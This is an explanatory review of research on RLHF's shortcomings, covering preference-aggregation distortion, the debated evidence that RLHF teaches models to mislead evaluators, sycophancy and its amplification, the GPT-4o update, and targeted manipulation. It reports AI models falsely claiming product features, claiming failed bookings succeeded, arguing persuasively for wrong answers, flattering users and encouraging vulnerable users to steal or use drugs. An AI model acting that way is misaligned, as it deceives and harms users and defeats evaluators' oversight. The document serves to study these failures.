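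In the proof's example, s is 4.6 and about 2.3% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The minority's strong preference exactly balances the majority's weak one, so every answer wins half its comparisons. No method can identify the special answer from these comparisons, even though its average value is about 2.3 times that of any other answer.

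Some methods come closer to this limit than others. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons. For large s, the worst-case distortions are roughly as follows.

| Method | No limit on distance from the starting model | KL limit on distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | s/2 | s/2 |
| RLHF | between s and s²/4 | can grow exponentially with s |

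Nash learning has the best possible guarantee for limiting the damage, but it would also choose A over B because A wins most comparisons.

RLHF's exponential case needs three answers, X, Y and Z. In this example, s is 10. Nearly all users value Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, but one user in 5,000 values Y at 1 and the others at 0. If almost every comparison includes Z, both X and Y nearly always lose. Y loses slightly less often because the few users who value it almost always choose it, so it gets a higher reward than X. If the starting model hardly ever produces Z and the KL limit keeps it that way, RLHF trains the model to produce Y rather than X. Users value X at 0.1 on average and Y at 0.0002, so the distortion is about 500.

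### A decent utilitarian aligner

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" and trace the exponential failure to a mismatch between the comparison data, where an answer like Z is very common, and the starting model, which almost never gives it. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

One analysis covers RLHF with clipped rewards, which keep scores within a fixed range. In a representative case, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to s × B, apart from logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the data and its probability in the starting model. If no answer is more than 1,000 times as common in one as in the other, B is 6.9. When the data and the starting model give each answer the same probability, distortion is at most proportional to s,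 which is the best any method can guarantee up to a constant factor.

This is another reason to keep collecting comparisons of the current model's answers. Developers who reuse comparisons of other models' answers have less protection.

"Decent" is relative to what any method can guarantee. A plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* goes further, saying that with matching data RLHF can produce a model "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". That may be true for many populations, but the lower limit Gölz and colleagues found rules it out as a general guarantee.

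Gölz and colleagues assume that benefits can be compared between people, that every user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with the same s, and that comparisons come from the population the model will serve. They also consider one prompt at a time and do not address how a model generalises between prompts. Oko and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry choices and the aim of high average benefit, but add clipping and a limit on the mismatch. These guarantees do not apply if some labels record no preference or if labelers want different things from users. Gölz and colleagues also consider high average benefit necessary but not sufficient for alignment with a varied population, since the average can be high even when some people are treated unfairly.

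Some of the loss comes from giving everyone the same policy. A model that gave A to the users who prefer it and B to the rest would provide 11 units on average, compared with 8 for always giving B. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a way to train a policy that responds to a user's groups, which a chatbot might infer from her settings or saved instructions. The researchers tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Distortion approaches 1 when members of a group share a favourite that the policy is allowed to choose. But if a user's groups are unrelated to what she wants, the worst case is as bad as before.

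## Whether approval rises without better work

Disputes about labelers' choices are hard to settle when nobody knows which choice was right. But some tasks have a known right answer, such as a reading question with an answer key or a program that has to pass a set of tests. On these tasks, researchers can separately measure how often people approve of a model's work and how often the work is correct. If RLHF wins approval by improving the work, both rates should rise.

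### More approval, same accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that approval rose and accuracy did not. They distinguish three rewards:

- True correctness is what the developer wants. Establishing it usually takes experts with plenty of time, which costs too much for large-scale training.
- Human judgment is the verdict of one person with limited time.
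- The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for human judgment, such as a reward model.

Since the training reward imitates human judgment, a policy that exploits its weaknesses may also fool people it has never been tested on.

The reading questions came from QuALITY, whose passages are around 5,000 tokens long. The model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one and wrote an argument for its choice. For programming, it wrote Python solutions to APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

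Wen and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They fine-tuned both on example answers, then applied reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two reward models. A task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and a general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

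New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. In the reading task, 35 people had the full passage and three minutes per answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
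|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so differences in which questions each version failed do not affect it.

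These figures also show where the extra approval went. A wrong verdict is either a wrong output approved or a right output rejected. If correctness stays the same, then

rise in wrong outputs approved = (rise in approval + rise in wrong verdicts) / 2

with everything measured as a share of all outputs. For programming, this comes to (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, which is the entire rise in approval. With the general reward model, it is 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific one, it is 10.8 points, more than the whole rise, so people must have approved fewer correct answers than before. Their verdicts on that model were wrong 58.5% of the time, and a coin toss would have been wrong only 50% of the time.

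The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the RLHF model's output. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions, and on the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The increase in errors was also widespread, since over 70% of the readers and nine of the ten programmers made more errors when judging the RLHF model's output.

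Before RLHF, the reading model often argued for wrong answers so badly that people noticed, for example by starting with one answer and then defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented or selectively chosen evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people relied more on their own tests. In one example, the RLHF model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official tests. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the official tests, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

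Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. False approvals rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the reward did not depend on the quality of the argument, and the unconvincing arguments left many evaluators unsure. Better work can therefore fail to win more approval when people can't see that it is better.

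None of this shows that the models were trying to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. It spotted bad code nearly perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. Perhaps the RLHF model had no hidden intention, or perhaps the probe measured the wrong signal.

### The missing passages

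Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this effect may come from mistakes in the set-up. When they first ran the original code on the reading task with the general reward model, reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The fine-tuned model that Wen and colleagues released already answered B 88.5% of the time before any RLHF.

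This happened because the code cut the prompt to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions could not be answered from the shortened ones. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge, since it answered 95% and 92% of these questions correctly when it had the full passage.

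The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. Without the passage, they could not tell real quotations from invented ones. When a policy usually can't find the answer and its grader can't check it, training can teach the policy little except how to write arguments that sound right.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, and told the reward model which quotations appeared in the passage. To see how much the full passage mattered, they also tested the new model and prompts with the passages shortened or missing as before.

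| Version | Passage | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, repeated | Shortened for the policy, missing for the reward model | Fell slightly |
| New model and prompts | Shortened for the policy, missing for the reward model | Stayed near chance |
| New model and prompts | Full text for both | Rose from 49% to 72% |

The training curve in the paper's appendix runs from 36% to 70%. Either pair of figures shows that RLHF with a general reward model made the answers much more accurate when the policy and its grader both had access to the passage.

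The middle version is less reassuring than Chandna and colleagues suggest. They say that reward hacking (getting a high reward by an unintended route) had already disappeared, because accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. But Wen and colleagues claimed only that approval can rise without correctness improving, and a rising reward with accuracy stuck near chance fits that description. The full passage seems to have made the important difference.

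Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study in their re-examination, so nobody knows whether the improved model's remaining errors would fool people. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although they expect the same problems there. They did not separate the effects of the new model and the new prompts, and they had to retune other training settings, including the KL penalty. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, which was a lot for their academic budget.

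For programming, Chandna and colleagues checked the data but did not repeat the reinforcement learning. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This could have encouraged dense programs, which people find harder to check, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if it explained most of the programming result.

### The reply, and what survives

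In a longer version of their post, Chandna and colleagues published a reply from Wen's team. The team says the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because the aim was to study what follows from flawed supervision. They say they did not prompt the language models to deceive, train them on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people with little time can't check long documents either. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that "intentionality is a spectrum".

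This is a fair defence against the charge that they built the deception in, but it is less convincing on realism. A person with three minutes can at least look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The people in the earlier debate studies that the reply cites had help, such as a tool that verified quotations. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about documents would normally let it read them. The original paper should also have made the set-up clearer. Its appendix omits the passage from the listed inputs of both the reward model and the policy, although the policy's inputs did include part of it, so a reader could not have worked out what was missing.

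The reading result therefore provides little evidence about ordinary RLHF. It does show what can happen when neither the policy nor the grader has the information it needs, an extreme case of the problem of judges with partial information.

The programming result is stronger. The models trained on true correctness presumably had the same length limits but misled people much less, so the limits probably didn't cause most of the problem. The more likely cause is that the reward depended on only two easy tests. But no labeler's preference entered that reward, so the experiment is evidence about weak grading in general.

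Higher accuracy would not by itself show that a model had stopped misleading people. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as Chandna and colleagues found, while people's approval of wrong answers rises from 41% to 65%, as Wen and colleagues found. Users would be misled slightly less often, since the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved would fall from 21% (0.51 × 0.41) to 18% (0.28 × 0.65). But each wrong answer would be much harder to catch. Both sides could then be right, though confirming this would require a human study.

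### Ratings before and after the outcome

In the reading and programming tasks, evaluators could in principle have judged the answers correctly with more time, but people who ask for advice may not learn whether it was right until after they have acted on it. *RLHS* tests what happens when a model learns from ratings that customers give before they know how their purchase turned out.

The researchers built a simulated online shop. A customer has to choose between three products and needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the customer can't. The benefit to the customer is

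- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the feature
- the lowest price of any product with the feature, divided by the price paid, for buying a product that has it

so the best possible purchase is worth 1.

No people took part in the training. Llama 3.1 70B played the customers, talked to the chatbots of two shops, and chose the shop whose service was more satisfactory. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons. In a separate check, a majority of 30 people preferred the same shop as the simulated customer in each of ten scenarios, which is encouraging, though ten scenarios are few.

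As training went on, customers' ratings rose but their benefit fell. On a scale from −1 to 1, the final Llama 2 model had an average rating of 0.97 and an average benefit of −0.71. Training with DPO instead of reinforcement learning gave 0.95 and −0.51. The chatbots had learned to claim that products had the required feature when they did not.

The researchers then had the simulated customers give feedback only after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Ratings fell to 0.41 with reinforcement learning and 0.35 with DPO, but the average benefit rose to 0.18 with both. The outcomes were also simulated, but the researchers argue that the method can work even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot can't improve a simulated outcome by describing the product more favourably.

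Two hundred people also used the chatbots. Half used a Llama 3 model trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on feedback given after the outcome. They rated the service once before they learned how their choice had turned out and once afterwards.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
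| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, though the one trained on immediate feedback was far less useful. Its users would have done better on average to buy nothing. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with the benefit they received, so collecting more such ratings would not have revealed the problem.

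The human study shows that the timing of feedback matters, but it did not include the model before this training, so the evidence that training on immediate feedback made the chatbot worse comes from the simulation. The task also made lying unusually effective, because customers had no other source of information and never came back after a bad purchase. A labeler with the product table would have caught the false claims immediately. Hindsight is more useful when nobody has such a table, as with medical or career advice, but the outcomes are then much harder to simulate.

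### Claims that stop tracking beliefs

A chatbot might make more false claims because training has made its information less accurate, or because its statements no longer depend on that information. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations using the models trained for *RLHS*. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

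The study used 1,200 shopping scenarios, with three versions of each. In one version, the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another, it lacked the feature, and in the third, the chatbot had no information about whether the product had it. The table shows how often the Llama 3 chatbot claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the chatbot was told | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
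|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 showed the same pattern. When the product lacked the feature, its false claims rose from 18.8% to 70.9%.

To measure belief, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then compared this with what it told the customer:

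bullshit index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is near 1 when the model's claims are almost unrelated to its beliefs, and near 0 when its claims closely follow its beliefs or reliably state the opposite. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

This evidence bears more directly than the approval figures on whether a model is trying to help. An assistant that meant well but was mistaken would still tell customers what it believed. But the model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not show what it believes. The training rewarded conversations with customers, not answers to such questions, so it may have changed how the model talks to customers without changing how it answers tests. In that case, the gap is between two habits, and calling one of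 them the model's real belief assumes what the experiment is supposed to show. Even then, the model did not give the customer the right information, which it could give when asked in another way.

Liang and colleagues also looked for paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After RLHF, paltering in the shop rose by 57.8%. Each instance also did more harm, lowering the customer's benefit by an estimated 0.89, compared with 0.49 before. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, paltering and three other kinds of misleading language rose by only 8–10%. These figures are less certain than the counts of false claims, because an AI judge did the labelling and people who labelled the same kinds of language agreed with one another only slightly better than chance.

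The "before RLHF" model had probably already been through Meta's own post-training, since it replies like a polite chat assistant in the published examples. If so, whatever RLHF Meta used had left a model that usually admitted when a product lacked a feature, and further training on the ratings of uninformed customers undid this. The harm would then come from the raters' limited information, not from reinforcement learning or comparisons as such. Companies that train on their users' ratings face a similar risk, since users often rate an answer before trying it.

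### What programmers like and what helps them

In *RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), more than 200 programmers worked on coding tasks with help from language models, through either autocomplete or a chat window. Models with better benchmark scores made the programmers more productive, though not in proportion to the difference in scores. The programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance, even though programmers can usually run the code they are given and so ought to have better-informed preferences than shoppers.

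The study compared different models, not one model before and after RLHF, so it doesn't show that training on programmers' preferences would make a model worse. It also included only a handful of models, so it could have missed a weak correlation. But it suggests that even skilled users with a working program in front of them may not know which assistant helps them most, so a developer who trained a model on their preferences could not assume that it would make them more productive.

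### An experiment that could settle it

Chandna and colleagues fixed the information but did not test people, while Wen and colleagues tested people after training with faulty information. A better experiment would do both. It would start from one fine-tuned model, give the policy and every reward model the full passage, and compare four versions:

- the fine-tuned model with no further training
- RLHF on labels from people with three minutes per answer
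- RLHF on labels from people with ample time and a tool for checking quotations
- reinforcement learning on true correctness

New evaluators would then judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them. The main measure should be how often they approve wrong answers, counting only questions that every version got wrong. Otherwise, a more accurate model could look more misleading just because its remaining errors are on harder questions.

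The study would take about 156 hours of judging, close to the 150 hours that Wen and colleagues spent on theirs. Researchers would need about 390 wrong answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approvals from 41% to 51%. A model that is right 72% of the time would give that many in about 1,400 questions, but researchers would need more questions to find enough that all four versions get wrong. Judging the wrong answers and an equal number of right ones, at three minutes each, would take about 39 hours per version.

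If RLHF on the quick labels raised accuracy and left false approvals unchanged, that would greatly strengthen the case that it brings models closer to what users want. If it raised both, users would get better answers on average but have more trouble spotting the bad ones. If false approvals rose with the quick labels but not with the careful ones, the remedy would be to give labelers more time and better tools. If they rose with both kinds of label, but not with training on true correctness, that would support the critics' view that the problem is training on people's judgments at all. The researchers should also repeat the experiment on harder questions, because the critics predict that the gap between approval and correctness will widen as labelers make more mistakes.

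## Why models learn to agree with users, and what that does to users

The shoppers in the *RLHS* experiments rated a bad chatbot highly because they had no way of knowing it was wrong. People may also prefer an answer that serves them badly because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is endorsing a user's view or conduct because it is the user's, even when the view is mistaken or the conduct is wrong. It is the clearest case of people preferring one answer when another would serve them better.

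*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that sycophancy was already common. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and less if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. Developers had used human feedback to train all five assistants, so the feedback was an obvious possible cause.

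### Whether people prefer answers that agree with them

Sharma and colleagues studied the comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made for its helpful assistant. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. From these features alone, they predicted the crowdworkers' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

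Other things being equal, an answer was more likely to be chosen if it matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

In a second test, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the error higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Human labelers also preferred the explained corrections overall, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. The labelers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look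 anything up, so their mistakes show that persuasive writing can fool them, but not that people like to hear their own views.

Agreement is often appropriate, as when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid before scoring how agreeable the answers were. They examined the Anthropic data (HH-RLHF), votes by users of Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

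| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak, and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This counts against the idea that people generally reward flattery. The Chatbot Arena results are still worrying, because users there favoured agreement most when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Their preference was also about twice as strong when the stakes were high (16.3 points) as when they were low (7.8).

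Whether the preference for agreeable answers is "weak" also depends on how one treats ties. In HH-RLHF, the two answers were equally agreeable in 39.6% of pairs, and a reward model can't learn anything about agreement from those pairs. Among the rest, people preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. The figure is also 59% for Chatbot Arena, and 52% for Community Alignment.

### How training enlarges a small bias

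A bias of this size might seem too small to matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. They start from the exact solution to the RLHF problem, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. For any behaviour and any prompt, it follows that

change in frequency = covariance(behaviour, exp(reward/β)) / average of exp(reward/β)

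The covariance and the average are computed over the starting model's answers. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when answers showing the behaviour have a higher average exp(reward/β) than the others.

Suppose the user has stated a false belief, and each answer either agrees with it or doesn't. If p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, the formula becomes

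change in frequency = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / average of exp(reward/β)

where M₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) among answers that agree and M₀ is the average among the others.

Suppose a model starts out agreeing with users 20% of the time, and the reward model gives 1 point for agreement and 0 for correction. At an optimisation strength (1/β) of 1, M₁ is 2.72, M₀ is 1 and the overall average is 1.34. The agreement rate rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 / 1.34, or about 0.20, to about 40%. The table also shows a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time.

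| Optimisation strength (1/β) | Starting at 20% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 99.6% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that there is almost no amplification if the starting model is so confident in the facts that it hardly ever agrees with a false belief. The last column shows that this protection holds only while optimisation is fairly weak.

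When it is very weak, the exponential is close to a straight line and the formula simplifies to

change in frequency ≈ (1/β) × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

The direction then depends only on the difference between the two averages. In the example, at a strength of 0.1, the approximation gives 21.6%, which is correct to one decimal place. At a strength of 1, it gives 36% instead of 40%.

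Under stronger optimisation, a few answers with exceptional scores can reverse the change in how often the model agrees. Suppose agreeing always earns 1 point, while 90% of corrections earn nothing and the other 10%, which are unusually good, earn 3. Agreeing has the higher average reward, and at an optimisation strength of 0.5 its share of answers rises from 20% to 23%. At a strength of 2, the excellent corrections dominate and agreement's share falls to 4%. Similarly, a few pieces of very high-scoring flattery can dominate even when corrections score better on average.

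### From labels to the reward

The gap in rewards comes from the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that labelers prefer one answer to the other. Shapira and colleagues measure labelers' bias by averaging these log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing answer and a correcting one. When the formula describes labelers' choices exactly, the reward favours agreement on average if and only if this bias is positive. They also prove a version for labelers who follow the formula only roughly, in which the bias has to be larger than a margin for error.

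Weak optimisation can reduce agreement even when labelers prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose labelers choose agreeing answers over a correction 60% of the time in 90% of cases, but find the agreeing answers in the other 10% so obnoxious that they choose them only 1% of the time. Labelers then choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so weak optimisation would reduce it.

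A bias too small to notice in a single label can have a large effect. If agreeing with the user raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any feature, the reward gap would be 0.24. All else equal, agreement would rise from 20% to 24% at an optimization strength of 1, and to 74% at a strength of 10. In practice, labelers also reward truthfulness, which works against agreement with false beliefs.

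To test which effect is stronger, Shapira and colleagues took questions from the benchmarks that Sharma and colleagues had used. In each prompt, a user suggested an answer or challenged the model's. The researchers generated 64 answers per prompt that supported the user's stance and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The supportive answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for reward models from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

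The direction of the gap also predicted whether optimisation would increase or reduce sycophancy. When the researchers drew several answers from a separate model and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than after SFT alone.

These results are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large it is. The reward models scored answers that corrected the user higher on most prompts. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, so the reward models may have responded partly to an encouraging tone. Some prompts also don't contain a real error. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

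The mechanism may also explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against Claude 2's reward model. Picking the best of up to 32 answers made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes about who wrote a poem and to tailor feedback to the user's tastes. If the reward gap differs between kinds of request and between starting models, we have no reason to expect optimisation to change sycophancy in the same direction in every case.

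### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × ln(M₁/M₀), or zero if that is negative

In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, λ is 1 at every optimisation strength, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and leaves the share at 20%. They prove that the policy trained with this penalty is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, so it keeps as much as possible of what else the training achieved.

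Shapira and colleagues have not tested the penalty, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a cruder penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy when a reward model was used to pick the best of several answers. Their penalty would stop sycophancy from growing, but a model that started at 20% would stay there. The penalty also requires a way to know which users are mistaken and a program that can detect agreement, which can be as subtle as which facts an answer mentions. Strong optimisation would tend to push a policy towards whatever forms of agreement the program missed.

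### Sources of agreement other than labelers

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues infer that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. Web text includes many examples of people agreeing with one another. But the researchers add that training with a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it, and training with Claude 2's reward model didn't.

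*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers another explanation for factual sycophancy, which is that models give too much weight to any claim in the prompt, and those claims most often come from the user. Such a model would look sycophantic even if it gave the user's view no special weight. Models also revise their answers towards positions from other sources, especially sources that the prompt presents as reliable. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models chose the outside source's answer more often. The explanation fits quiz questions better than flattery about a poem or a quarrel, where there is often no competing claim to follow.

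Replacing labelers with an AI judge can also introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each set of criteria and on a matching set for the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the desirable qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge.

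The effect is small, and the researchers chose the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to produce it. Of another 20 chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. But the gap was still growing when training stopped, and a developer who asks for a supportive assistant may well not check how the judge interprets "supportive".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a model becoming more sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began rolling out on 24 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and started restoring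 the previous version the next day.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." A few days earlier, OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

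Adding a useful signal to training can make a model agree with false beliefs more often if the signal has enough weight. Suppose the model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its responses before training. The primary signal scores agreement 1 point below a correction, and users' ratings score it 2 points above. If the ratings count for 20% of the total score, agreement is still 0.4 points behind, and training at a strength of 2 lowers its share of responses to 10%. If the ratings count for half, agreement is 0.5 points ahead, and the same training raises its share to 40%. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

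OpenAI's checks before the launch had the same weakness as the training. The model's results on standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

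These accounts are OpenAI's own. The company called them an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of versions with and without the user ratings. They are still unusually direct evidence, because OpenAI had both versions and the training records. They also complicate the critics' case, because if OpenAI is right, the primary reward signal had been restraining sycophancy. The problem would then be how OpenAI chose and weighted feedback, not reinforcement learning itself.

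### Ratings from users and ratings from labelers

Users know what they wanted from a prompt, while labelers have to guess, and user ratings are free and arrive continuously. But labelers have instructions and can ask the researchers about hard cases. They also have nothing to gain from being told that a business plan is brilliant, unlike the user who wrote it.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt judges the answers. Labelers may favour answers that match their own beliefs, and an independent labeler will share only some of the user's misconceptions. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, is consistent with this conjecture, although that site differs from the other datasets in many ways.

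*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model in conversation with the person who will rate it can also learn what that particular kind of person rewards. The researchers repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users on the latest version of Llama 3 8B, then trained the model on those ratings. The users asked for advice on personal problems, bookings, risky choices and politics.

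Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already been through safety training. The model learned to respond to a failed booking by claiming that it had succeeded, or by suggesting that the user might not want to travel after all. It also learned to support users' political views, however extreme, and to encourage people who said they wanted to use drugs or steal.

In the first experiments, every simulated user could be won over in this way. For the personal-advice setting, the researchers then had most users give sensible ratings and only a small share reward encouragement to do harm. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encourage them, while giving the others suitable advice.

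Although 98% of the ratings were sensible, they did not prevent this, because the covariance formula applies to each prompt separately. If a prompt reveals that the user is easily led, only ratings from easily led people matter for that prompt. A paid labeler judging the same conversation from outside could have marked the encouragement down.

The study's main weakness is that no real people gave ratings. Llama 3 8B simulated most of the users, and Williams and colleagues generated the vulnerable ones by asking for traits that implied gullibility, which probably made them easier to spot than vulnerable real people would be. In one setting, which they call unrealistic, users who took a harmful action then had a good experience. They defend it by arguing that the result would hold even if only a small minority of real users behaved this way.

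The remedies they tried did not work well. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes better.

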